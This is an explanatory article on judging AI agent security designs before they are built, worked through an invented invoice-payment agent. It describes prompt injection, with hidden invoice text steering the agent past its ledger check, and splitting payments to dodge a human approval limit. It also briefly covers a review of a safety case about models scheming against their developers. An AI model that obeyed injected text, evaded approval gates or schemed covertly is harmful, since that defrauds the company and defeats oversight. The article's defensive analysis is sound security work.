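# Evaluating an AI agent security design before it is built: what the evidence can show

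## Agent security designs that exist only on paper

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or payment services. Researchers and companies have proposed many designs for keeping agents secure, and they often publish a design before anyone has built it. With no running system to test, they support the design with worked examples, logical arguments, simulations, and lists that pair each threat with a countermeasure. Anyone who reviews, buys or builds on such a design needs to know how much this evidence can show.

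The payment agent is an invented example of such a design. A company receives invoices from suppliers by email. The agent reads each invoice, checks it against the company's ledger and pays it through a tool connected to the bank. A payment gate, a short piece of fixed code outside the language model, sits between the agent and the bank. The gate passes a payment if the payee's account is on an approved list and the amount is at most €5,000. Larger payments need a person's approval, and a request from another agent must carry a digital signature. Nobody has built any of this, so a reviewer could examine only the description.

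The main danger is that money goes to the wrong account. Criminals already achieve this without AI by writing to an accounts department in a supplier's name and giving new bank details. This is a form of business email compromise, which cost victims $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud cost more. The $3 billion includes frauds that don't involve invoices, so it isn't an estimate of what agents would lose, but it does show why someone would attack one.

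An agent that reads the same inbox can fall for the same lie. It can also follow an instruction that a human clerk would dismiss, such as a line in the invoice telling it to skip the ledger and pay at once. The gate should stop the payment in both cases, because it compares the account number with a list and never reads the email. But it would not stop a payment to a listed supplier who bills €4,000 for goods that never arrived, since it checks the account and the amount but not the ledger. The model checks the ledger, so an attacker who can steer the model can steer that check too.

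### The basic concepts

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. In the payment agent, the scaffolding is the ordinary program that feeds invoices to the model and passes on its requests. A tool is any function the model can call, such as fetching mail, querying the ledger or ordering a transfer. Security engineers worry most about the transfer because it changes something outside the agent, and NIST limited its request to agents that can make lasting changes of this kind.

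Prompt injection means instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the model then follows as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of the input is data, so that the database engine can never run it. A language model has no such division to enforce. It receives the company's instructions and a stranger's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to give priority to its instructions or by marking the untrusted passages. David C thinks there is a good chance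 that nothing will ever remove prompt injection the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

The payment agent spends the company's money under delegated authority, meaning authority the company has lent it. The classic failure of delegated authority is the "confused deputy", a program with broad authority that someone with less authority tricks into acting on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. As a precaution, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds on the principle that a delegate's authority should be a strict subset of the delegator's. A stricter rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. The payment agent breaks this rule because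 it reads mail from strangers while holding a bank tool, and the design includes the gate to compensate.

A trust boundary is a place where information or authority passes between parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust. The payment agent has at least three: where a supplier's email reaches the model, where the model's payment request reaches the gate, and where requests from other agents come in. The design places a policy check at the second boundary, a fixed rule that software applies to a proposed action before it happens. David C advises designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards like this one, which constrain what the system can do, than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

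*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, also argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the security rules in the system around it. The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents and argues that following established principles of systems security could have prevented them, but it makes that argument about systems that did not exist.

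All of this depends on a threat model, a statement of what the design protects, who might attack it, what they can do and which parts the designer assumes are trustworthy. The payment agent's design protects the company's money. Its designer might first assume that the attacker is an outsider who can send any email but cannot alter the gate's code or the approved list, and that the bank, the gate, the list and the person who approves large payments are trustworthy. Small changes to these assumptions can overturn the verdict on the design. If a clerk adds accounts to the list whenever a supplier emails new bank details, the outsider can alter the list after all, and the gate will pass the fraudulent payment while working as designed.

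### What counts as a conceptual framework

A conceptual framework is a security design described in enough detail for others to analyse, but no working system implements all of it. The payment agent's design is an example. A reader can work out what the gate would do with a €3,000 payment to an account that is not on the list, and can argue about whether it should. Titles are little help in identifying conceptual frameworks, because authors call them frameworks, architectures or protocols.

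A taxonomy of threats classifies the ways agents can go wrong but doesn't propose anything to build. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, maintains a catalogue of threats to agents, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacker tactics against AI systems. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) drew on 66 studies to classify threats by the part of the agent they affect, the trust boundary involved, the security property they violate (such as confidentiality) and the kind of agent on which researchers have tried them. They warn that documenting a threat doesn't show that it works in practice. They selected 22 studies that had carried out a concrete attack on an agent and released code, data or other materials. Seven of these also tested a defence. Because the selection excluded studies without public materials,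 these counts don't describe the whole field. Even so, a design that addresses every threat in a catalogue may include untested defences against threats that nobody has demonstrated.

A taxonomy can be hard to distinguish from a framework. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) sorts both risks and mitigations into four layers (Core, Connection, Cognition and Compliance). The paper describes the result as conceptual and leaves the metrics, benchmarks and tools needed to apply it for future work. A reader can use such a scheme to classify a forged invoice, but working out whether the payment would go through requires a design more like the payment gate, with a stated rule.

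Standards set requirements that many different designs could meet. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223. Even if the payment agent met these requirements, that would not show whether its gate and list would stop this particular fraud.

A prototype is a design implemented as running code. *AgentWard* (2026) describes a security architecture with five layers of protection, implemented as an extension to the agent software OpenClaw. Among other things, it checks for contaminated tool results and uses pattern matching to intercept dangerous commands. A running prototype does not necessarily come with measurements, and *AgentWard* examines two attack chains and emphasizes where the controls sit rather than benchmark totals. A deployed product, unlike a prototype, has users who depend on it. Tallam notes that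 Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, two engines that evaluate access rules for ordinary software, are widely used. A company could write the payment gate's rules in either one, but the rest of the design would still be unbuilt, and the engine's track record would not apply to the agent around it.

### Degrees of "not implemented"

"Not implemented" covers several situations, and it helps to ask what exactly exists. For the payment agent the possibilities would look like this:

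- Prose and diagrams only. There is a document that describes the agent, the gate and the approval step. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, works at this level, with reasoned propositions, a résumé-screening example and a prototype left to future work.
- A simulation of the design. Someone writes a program that generates imaginary invoices and attackers and applies the gate's rule to them, with no language model reading anything and no bank. Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol*, simulated up to 1,000 agents after an attempt to integrate real cryptographic libraries ran into build problems.
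- One component in code. The gate exists and accepts or refuses test requests, while the agent that would send them is a stand-in. Tallam built the core of a policy engine this way and modelled the agent and the enforcement systems around it.
- A full prototype that nobody has deployed. A real model reads a test inbox and sends requests through the real gate to a dummy bank account.

The full prototype is not a conceptual framework, because it implements the whole design in a working system. It still lacks real suppliers, real staff under time pressure and attackers with money to gain. The other three are all conceptual frameworks, however much code accompanies them. If an engineer sends a million requests through the finished gate and every decision agrees with the rule, the test shows that the code follows the rule. The company would still need to find out how often the model would misread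 an invoice, and whether a tired manager would approve a forged one for €40,000.

### Why people evaluate designs this early

A design is easy to change while it is still text. Tallam describes a customer-support agent that needs a person's approval for refunds above a certain amount, but could reach the same total through a series of smaller credits. The payment gate has the same weakness, because a €9,000 payment that needs approval can be split into two €4,500 payments to the same listed account that don't. A careful reader can find this without running anything, and can fix it by adding a sentence about cumulative totals. Once the gate is live, the same fix means changing software that moves money, testing it again and searching past payments for any that were split and avoided approval.

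David C also gives a historical reason. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears the same pattern with prompt injection as companies build language models into most of their applications. This history is a good argument for thinking about security at the design stage, but it is weaker support for any particular way of checking a design on paper, because SQL injection had a clean technical fix available and prompt injection may not.

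People may also adopt a design long before its authors have tested it. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) offers corporate security chiefs and engineering teams a layered framework as a step-by-step approach to securing agents. Arora and Hastings validated the framework by mapping it to the tactics in MITRE ATLAS. A security chief who follows the steps is therefore relying on that mapping, perhaps without considering what it can establish.

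Some decisions about an agent security design have to be made before it is built. A journal referee has to judge a manuscript by a deadline. A buyer comparing two suppliers may have to choose between their architecture documents, and a company's risk committee has to approve a payment agent before anyone gets the budget to build it. In January 2026, NIST asked the public which methods could anticipate, identify and assess threats while an agent system is still in development, and how mature those methods are. The second question suggests that the agency did not consider the matter settled.

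### What the available methods have to answer

A design-only evaluation assesses a conceptual framework without running the complete system. Four methods are usual. Threat analysis matches countermeasures to a list of threats. A walkthrough traces one specified case through the design step by step. Structural argument and proof derive a property from stated assumptions. Simulation runs a simplified model of the design, its surroundings and its attackers. A reader can test each method by asking what result it could have given if the design were bad.

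Suppose the payment gate checked the payee's name against the approved list but ignored the account number. A fraudster could then get paid by giving an approved supplier's name with his own account number. The threat analysis might not reveal this flaw, because its author would still list the payment gate as the protection against paying a fraudster. A walkthrough would expose it only if the example paired an approved name with a new account number. A proof that no payment can bypass the gate would still be valid. A simulation programmed to refuse every fraudulent payee would report that every attack failed. Building the agent and attacking it would give more chances to find the flaw, but these tests would also miss it if nobody tried an approved name.

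## Kinds of security claim and what counts as evidence for them

The author of an agent security design may write that it "secures" agents, a word that could stand for several different claims. Evidence for one of them can be worthless for another. Someone could make any of these six claims about the payment agent:

- The design has a flaw. For example, splitting a €9,000 payment in two avoids the need for approval. One worked example is enough to establish this.
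- The design is complete and consistent enough to build. A programmer could write the gate from the description without guessing. At present this is false, because the limit is in euros and the description doesn't explain what to do with an invoice in dollars.
- The design covers a list of threats. It has a countermeasure for each threat on a stated list, such as forged invoices, prompt injection and impersonation of another agent. This is a coverage claim, and a reader can check it line by line.
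- The design guarantees a property under assumptions. No payment reaches an account that is off the approved list, provided that every payment passes through the gate and only authorised staff can edit the list. A conditional guarantee like this can be perfectly valid and still useless, if the assumptions are false.
- The design works against real attackers. Companies that use the gate lose less money to fraud than they would without it, preferably by a stated amount. This is an effectiveness claim.
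- The design is affordable and usable. A manager has time to check every payment above €5,000 properly, and honest suppliers still get their money on time.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. The gate has the splitting flaw but might still stop most invoice fraud, because a fraudster whose account is not on the list gains nothing by splitting a payment. A design with a countermeasure for every listed threat and a valid proof could fail in its first month because the manager gets eighty approval requests a day and approves them all. Arora and Hastings's mapping to MITRE ATLAS supports a coverage claim, but a security chief who adopts their framework probably hopes it will be effective.

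Effectiveness claims also go out of date, because attackers notice a defender's methods and change their behaviour in response. Roque (2017), in *Validating Computer Security Methods*, draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener to contrast this with physics, since nature doesn't change in response to a physicist's methods. If a payment gate halved fraud in one year, the figure would hold for that year's attackers and software. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, therefore treat a security claim as a scientific theory rather than a theorem. The claim is relative to a particular system and model of the attacker, and it lasts until somebody finds an attack that the model left out.

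### Herley's asymmetry

Some security claims have a more basic problem, which is that no evidence could ever count against them. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues this in steps:

1. To call a system secure is to say that certain bad outcomes will not happen, with no end date.
2. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure. A period without one doesn't show that the system is secure, because the attack may be still to come.
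3. So nobody can ever observe that a system is secure.
4. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks the measure.
5. Since nobody can observe that a system is secure, no observation can refute the claim.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the advice that a secure password must be longer, because someone could still guess his tomorrow. Likewise, suppose a consultant insists that every payment agent must require signatures on requests from other agents. A company that has managed without them for a decade can't prove him wrong, because it may have been lucky.

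Claims of sufficiency, however, can be refuted. If the consultant says that signatures are enough to stop forged requests, a single forged request that gets through proves him wrong. Herley concludes that the list of recommended security measures can only grow, because new attacks, real or imagined, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. There is also no good way to rank the measures. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely on which advice to ordinary users matters most.

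The result can be a set of demands that nobody could meet. A unique random password for each account is one way to stop a breach at one site from affecting another, but requiring this for 100 accounts, with 40 random bits per password, would make the user memorise 4,525 bits, including which password belongs to which account. Designers who work on paper may be especially prone to this, because they can add a box to a diagram with no effort, while the company later has to maintain the software and process the approvals.

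The weaker claim that a measure *improves* security may still be hard to test. Suppose that companies with and without signature checks suffer equal losses. A defender of signatures can reply that the checks are a backup that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers found an easier route this time, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the figures. Any of these replies might be correct. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would probably require millions of users over several years.

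Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For the payment agent, the claim might be that fewer forged payment requests from another agent reach the bank with the signature check than without it. If a test with forged requests finds no difference, the claim is false.

### Objections to the asymmetry

The argument is valid, but it applies to fewer claims than it may seem to. It assumes that security has no end date, and Herley exempts claims that specify an interval from his proof. For example, a prediction that an agent without signature checks will lose money to a forged request within twelve months can turn out to be wrong. The argument also concerns claims that a measure is necessary, and none of the six claims about the payment agent is of that kind. Claims of necessity tend to appear in the reasons authors give for including each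 component, so a reviewer should look for them there.

Some cryptographers draw the opposite lesson and trust proof. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote Hugo Krawczyk, who holds that there can be no empirical evidence for the security of a design, and that only a formal mathematical model can show that attacks are infeasible. Herley and van Oorschot agree that observation can't show this, but argue that a proof can't either, because it covers a mathematical system rather than the real one that attackers target.

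Herley and van Oorschot distinguish deductive claims from empirical ones. A deductive claim follows from definitions and assumptions, so no observation can contradict it. An empirical claim describes the world and can be wrong. They find that security researchers often mix the two, as in the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" means "longer", this is true by definition and implies nothing about break-ins. It becomes informative only when combined with a fact about the world, such as that attackers are trying to guess keys and would find 128 bits much harder. The claim that an agent with a payment gate is more secure than one without also needs such a fact, which could be that most fraudsters want the money sent to accounts that are not on the gate's list.

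Herley argues that a successful attack will reveal when a designer's proof wrongly assumes that attackers *cannot* do something, but nothing will ever reveal when it wrongly assumes that they *can*. In the second case, the company keeps paying for a defence against an ability attackers don't have.

In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) accepts that a formal guarantee may not hold for the real system, but he thinks the gap can be narrowed. He proposes a loop in which engineers prove that the system has a property, attack the real system, and use any successful attack to correct the proof's assumptions, its list of required properties or the system itself before repeating the proof. Some properties are missing from the list because nobody thought to require them. For example, in 2018 Google released an Android tool that let users crop images, and in 2023 researchers found that the part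 users had cropped out was still in the file.

Reviewers of the payment agent could run some of this loop on paper. For example, they could require the clerk who adds accounts on the strength of an email to phone the supplier on a known number first, and then check the conditional guarantee again. But Böhme's loop depends on attacks against the deployed system, which can exploit details that the description omits, and the payment agent has not been built. The loop also stops when nobody can find another attack, which does not show that none exists. Böhme warns that a system may seem secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. There is no money to steal from a design on paper, so a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that it is secure.

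### Evidence as a comparison of probabilities

Herley's argument concerns what observation can settle conclusively. A risk committee usually needs less than that. It wants to know how much a favourable review should raise its confidence in a design, which requires a definition of evidence that allows for degrees.

On the usual definition, a result supports a claim only if the result is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. If it is equally probable either way, it is not evidence, however much work went into it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Good measured the weight of evidence as

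log [ P(e | c) / P(e | not c) ]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if c is false. When the two are equal the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing. Testers need a test oracle, a means of judging whether each output is correct. Suppose they checked their oracle extensively against the previous version of the software, and the requirements have changed a little since then. A bad oracle that goes wrong only on the new requirements could have passed the same check as a good one. Without more information about those requirements and the oracle, Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence no weight, even though it sounds strong.

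The same reasoning applies to reviews of a design. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 30% of agent security designs are sound, meaning that they would do what their authors claim. When authors review their own work, they pass 99% of the sound designs and 95% of the flawed ones. Hostile outside reviewers, who are trying to break the design, pass 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. For 1,000 designs, the results would be:

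| Review | Sound designs passed (of 300) | Flawed designs passed (of 700) | Share of passed designs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own | 297 | 665 | 31% |
| Hostile outside | 285 | 280 | 50% |

A pass from the author raises the probability that the design is sound from 30% to about 31%, since 297 / (297 + 665) ≈ 0.31. A pass from the hostile reviewers raises it to about 50%, so about half of the designs they pass are still flawed. The hostile reviewers reject more sound designs than the authors do (15 against 3), but their pass is stronger evidence because they also reject 420 of the flawed designs, while the authors reject only 35. If the hostile reviewers passed only 10% of flawed designs, their pass would raise the probability to about 80%.

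A second hostile review with the same pass rates would raise the 50% to about 71%, but only if its mistakes were independent of those in the first. Two reviewers who work from the same checklist will tend to miss the same flaws, in which case the second review adds much less.

A failed review is informative whoever carries it out. With these figures, 92% of the designs that fail their own author's review are flawed, as are 97% of those that fail the hostile review. This resembles a milder form of Herley's asymmetry, since a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. But readers seldom see the failures, because an author who finds a flaw can fix it and review the design again before publishing. Nearly every published design has therefore passed its review. The fix may well have improved the design, but worse designs are also published with a pass, so the pass doesn't help readers tell them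 apart.

Real reviews don't come with known pass rates. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that in most cases reviewers should judge the two probabilities informally, as low, medium or high, rather than invent numbers. That is often enough to show that a result would have been likely whether or not the claim was true.

Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Herley and van Oorschot describe scientists as seeking out severe tests in preference to observations they expect to agree with their theories. For example, a claim might be that nobody can spend more than €5,000 of the company's money without a person's approval. An evaluator could work out on paper how the approval gate would handle 10,000 separate invoices of random amounts from different suppliers, and every decision would be consistent with the claim. The decisions would also be consistent with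 it if split payments could get past the gate, so the exercise gives the claim almost no support on that point. The claim fails a far more severe test, which is two invoices for €4,500 from the same supplier on the same day.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a way of writing this sort of reasoning down so that other people can attack it. It has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two, usually through several smaller claims arranged as a tree. Engineers developed the method for safety-critical systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby date the structured safety case to the 1970s. A case for the payment agent could have the main claim that no payment reaches an account the company has not approved. It would rest on these smaller claims:

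- Every payment passes through the gate. The evidence is a diagram in which only the gate holds the bank's login details.
- The gate refuses any account that is not on the list. The evidence is the written rule.
- The list contains only accounts that the company has approved. The evidence is the procedure for editing the list.
- Money has no other way of reaching an unapproved account.

The last of these is easy to forget, but without it the other three could all be true and the main claim still false. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a side condition and want evidence for it too. They accept that a case will be incomplete early in a project, and suggest marking each gap with a claim that amounts to "something missing here" so that nobody forgets it. The case for the payment agent would need several such claims, starting with one for the gate's code.

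A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a clerk who adds any account that a supplier emails to him. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the diagram is older than the latest change to the design. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence or smaller claims to the conclusion. If the agent also had a company credit card, for instance, the claims about the gate could all hold while money left by another route. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" differently, for evidence that is too weak to support its claim.)

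Whoever writes a safety case must respond to each defeater by showing that the objection is mistaken, changing the system or the case to meet it, or openly accepting it as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example in which the claim is that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day, and a defeater challenges the evidence for that claim. The writer must also decide how much evidence is enough, because the method has no general threshold.

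The best-known weakness of assurance cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favouring what one already believes. The people who write a case are usually trying to get the system approved. Bloomfield and Rushby regard outside reviewers as a good defence, but reviewers tend to arrive only when the case is nearly finished.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates what outside reviewers can find. Google DeepMind had published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, with little contact with the company. One premise was that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers objected that severe harm can happen without stealth,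 citing Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. DeepMind had labelled its support for a related premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

This review shows that outsiders can read an argument, look for counterexamples, and catch what its authors missed. They can do the same for a design that hasn't been built, though one review can't establish how often they would succeed. Two of the reviewers tried weighing DeepMind's evidence by comparing probabilities, much as Bloomfield and Rushby propose. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they had little direct use for the results.

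Outside scrutiny of this kind seems to be rare in security. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that the people who create the security cases in the research literature mostly validate them themselves, with little industry involvement. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which analysed 112 studies, many cases about AI don't specify whether their items of evidence are independent, how much the evidence covers or whether anyone could reproduce it. A reader who doesn't know whether two favourable results are independent can't tell how much the second one adds.

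Many authors also leave out the defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial cases that mentioned none. Authors who do include defeaters tend to record them poorly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on assurance cases and related documentation in *Defeater Cards* (2026), and concluded that people handle defeaters in an ad hoc way that leaves room for gaming an audit and projecting false confidence. They want authors to record who raised each objection, what expertise that person had and, if the objection was dismissed, why.

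Counting defeaters is a poor substitute for such a record. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. A designer who thinks of two weak objections to the payment agent and answers both would score 2|2. A colleague who searches hard, finds twenty and answers all but two would score 18|20, which looks worse even though she tested her case much more severely.

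## Threat analysis: what a list of threats and countermeasures shows

A reviewer looking for objections to a design doesn't have to wait for them to occur to her. Threat analysis gives her a procedure, which is to go through the design part by part, ask what an attacker could do to each part, and write down what would stop him. STRIDE, a popular version from Microsoft, takes its name from six categories of threat:

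- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: denying an action afterwards.
- Information disclosure: obtaining information one has no right to see.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to the people who need it.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one isn't supposed to have.

### STRIDE applied to the payment agent

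The analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, which software processes it and where it ends up. A diagram of the payment agent could have 20 elements:

- Five external entities: the supplier, other agents, the clerk who edits the approved list, the manager who approves large payments, and the bank.
- Two processes: the agent and the payment gate.
- Three data stores: the inbox, the ledger and the approved list.
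- Ten data flows: supplier to inbox, inbox to agent, ledger to agent, other agents to agent, agent to gate, clerk to list, list to gate, gate to manager, manager to gate, and gate to bank.

She then marks the trust boundaries. There are boundaries for email, payment requests and other agents, and two more where arrows run from the clerk to the approved list and from the manager to the gate. The gate's code cannot check whether either person made a good decision.

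The categories that apply depend on the kind of element. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, gives the standard chart. The analyst considers spoofing and repudiation for an external entity, all six categories for a process, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data store or data flow. For the payment agent, she has (5 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (3 × 3) + (10 × 3) = 61 combinations of element and category to consider. The method also includes a catalogue of typical threats, and she strikes out any that her written assumptions exclude.

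With one threat from each category, her results might look like this:

| Category | Threat | Countermeasure in the design | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster writes as a supplier and gives a new bank account | The gate refuses accounts that are not on the list | The clerk may add the account to the list |
| Tampering | Hidden text in an invoice makes the model skip the ledger check | The gate still limits the payee and the amount | A listed supplier gets paid for goods that never arrived |
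| Repudiation | The manager denies having approved a €40,000 payment | None | The company can't show who approved it |
| Information disclosure | The model copies ledger entries into a payment's reference line | None | A supplier learns what its competitors charge |
| Denial of service | Junk invoices keep the agent too busy to pay real ones | None | Honest suppliers get their money late |
| Elevation of privilege | An agent with no right to spend money asks the payment agent to pay | Requests must carry a signature | The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that it may spend money |

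Three of the six rows have no countermeasure. The designer could address the repudiation threat by adding a log of approvals. Each empty cell is a specific criticism of the design that anyone can check against the description.

The analyst can use the categories as prompts, but she has to think of the specific threats herself. For example, the flaw that lets someone split a €9,000 payment in two belongs under elevation of privilege at the gate, but she will find it only if it occurs to her that a payment could be split. Prompt injection has no obvious category. One analyst might file it under tampering, because the attacker alters what the model reads, and another under spoofing, because the text is made to look like an instruction from the company.

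A table also treats threats one at a time. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, point out that defenders have to consider how an attacker could chain weaknesses, including weaknesses in different parts of the system. Suppose a fraudster persuades the clerk to list his account and then sends invoices for €4,900. The design has a countermeasure for unknown accounts and another for large payments, and he gets past both.

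### What the agent-specific schemes add

Microsoft designed STRIDE for ordinary software. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover threats such as poisoned training data and doesn't explicitly address interactions between agents. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats: the foundation model, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security, and the "agent ecosystem" in which agents interact with users and each other.

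The STRIDE diagram hides the payment agent's model inside a single box. With MAESTRO, the analyst would have to ask who trained the model, which software libraries it depends on and whether an attacker could falsify the monitoring data. Some of MAESTRO's other questions would waste her time. The ecosystem layer alone has 13 threats, including false ratings in an agent marketplace, and the payment agent isn't in a marketplace.

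OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications includes prompt injection, supply-chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", or giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Its newer Agentic Security Initiative focuses on how agents plan, remember and use tools. General threat-modelling methods can miss some of these threats. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three techniques on one system against the OWASP Top 10. The techniques did best on threats that arrive through a model's inputs, but had little or no coverage of supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency. A design that gives a language model access to a company's bank account fairly clearly needs to be checked for excessive agency.

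ATFAA, a scheme that Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, propose, has nine threats in five domains: the agent's reasoning, threats that persist over time, the actions it carries out, trust boundaries, and ways around governance. Each threat also has a STRIDE category. They derived the list mostly by theoretical analysis:

1. They reviewed research from 2023 to 2025 and recorded the threats, the affected parts of the agent and the proposed defences.
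2. They reasoned from common agent designs about how an attacker might exploit planning, memory and tools, including in ways that nobody had documented.
3. Seven security researchers and AI practitioners reviewed the draft for technical feasibility and relevance.
4. They examined past incidents, such as the failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and the architecture of popular agent software.

Narajala and Narayan acknowledge doing no extensive red teaming (trial attacks) on live systems. Seven experts can judge whether an attack is plausible, but their approval doesn't show how often it would succeed. The selection also favoured threats that agents create or worsen and that lack an established defence. That is reasonable for a supplement to STRIDE, but such a list could easily omit email fraud against a clerk, which may be the cheapest way to steal from the company.

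### How many threats people miss

Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on 57 computer science students in the last year of their master's degree. In the first two years of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers. Two experts decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's report. They used two measures:

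precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported / all threats that apply

The teams' average precision was 0.81 and their average recall was 0.36, so most of what they reported was right, but they missed nearly two thirds of what they should have found. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls and did slightly worse (0.76 and 0.31).

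Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The hours a team spent had no detectable connection with how many threats it found. Teams that rated the search as more difficult tended to find more, but Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students didn't realise how much they had missed. An analyst can be confident and produce a long table of threats but still miss many others.

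In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 master's students in 27 teams analyse a home monitoring system. Some teams considered each element of the diagram by itself, and the others considered pairs of interacting elements. Precision averaged 0.60 for both. Recall was 0.62 for single elements and 0.49 for interactions, a statistically significant difference. The more complicated instructions for analysing interactions may have lowered recall, despite the wider view.

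The students in the later experiment had higher recall, but they analysed a different system and the researchers compiled the answer key differently, so the result doesn't show that they were better at finding threats. In the newspaper study, a real threat that was missing from the catalogue didn't count as a miss, so the teams may have overlooked even more threats than the study counted.

Professionals might do better than students, but evidence about them is scarcer. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts also identify valuable assets and follow scenarios through the system. They observed 15 participants at two automotive organisations. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the participants using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones, a difference that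 a count of all threats would not show.

Even an incomplete analysis can improve a design. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams in the newspaper study assumed that the system would somehow check users' identities. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for the system to prove its identity to customers. Four teams are too few to prove much, but this is the kind of benefit a designer should hope for.

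### Threat lists from language models

A language model can write a long threat list in minutes, which makes it more important to know what such lists leave out. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two deliberately insecure applications so that they wouldn't need an expert's answer key. One had 7 known vulnerabilities and the other, an imitation bank, had 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE.

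ThreMoLIA's threats covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, while those from Microsoft's tool covered 39. The largest gap was in the bank's AI customer support, where Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities and ThreMoLIA's best runs missed none. However, the total of 65 combines two runs on the bank that had extra documentation. With only the diagram for the bank, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70, still well above the 39 for Microsoft's tool.

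The comparison didn't penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every possible attack would have scored 100%. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. That may be true, but each extra threat still adds to what a reviewer has to read.

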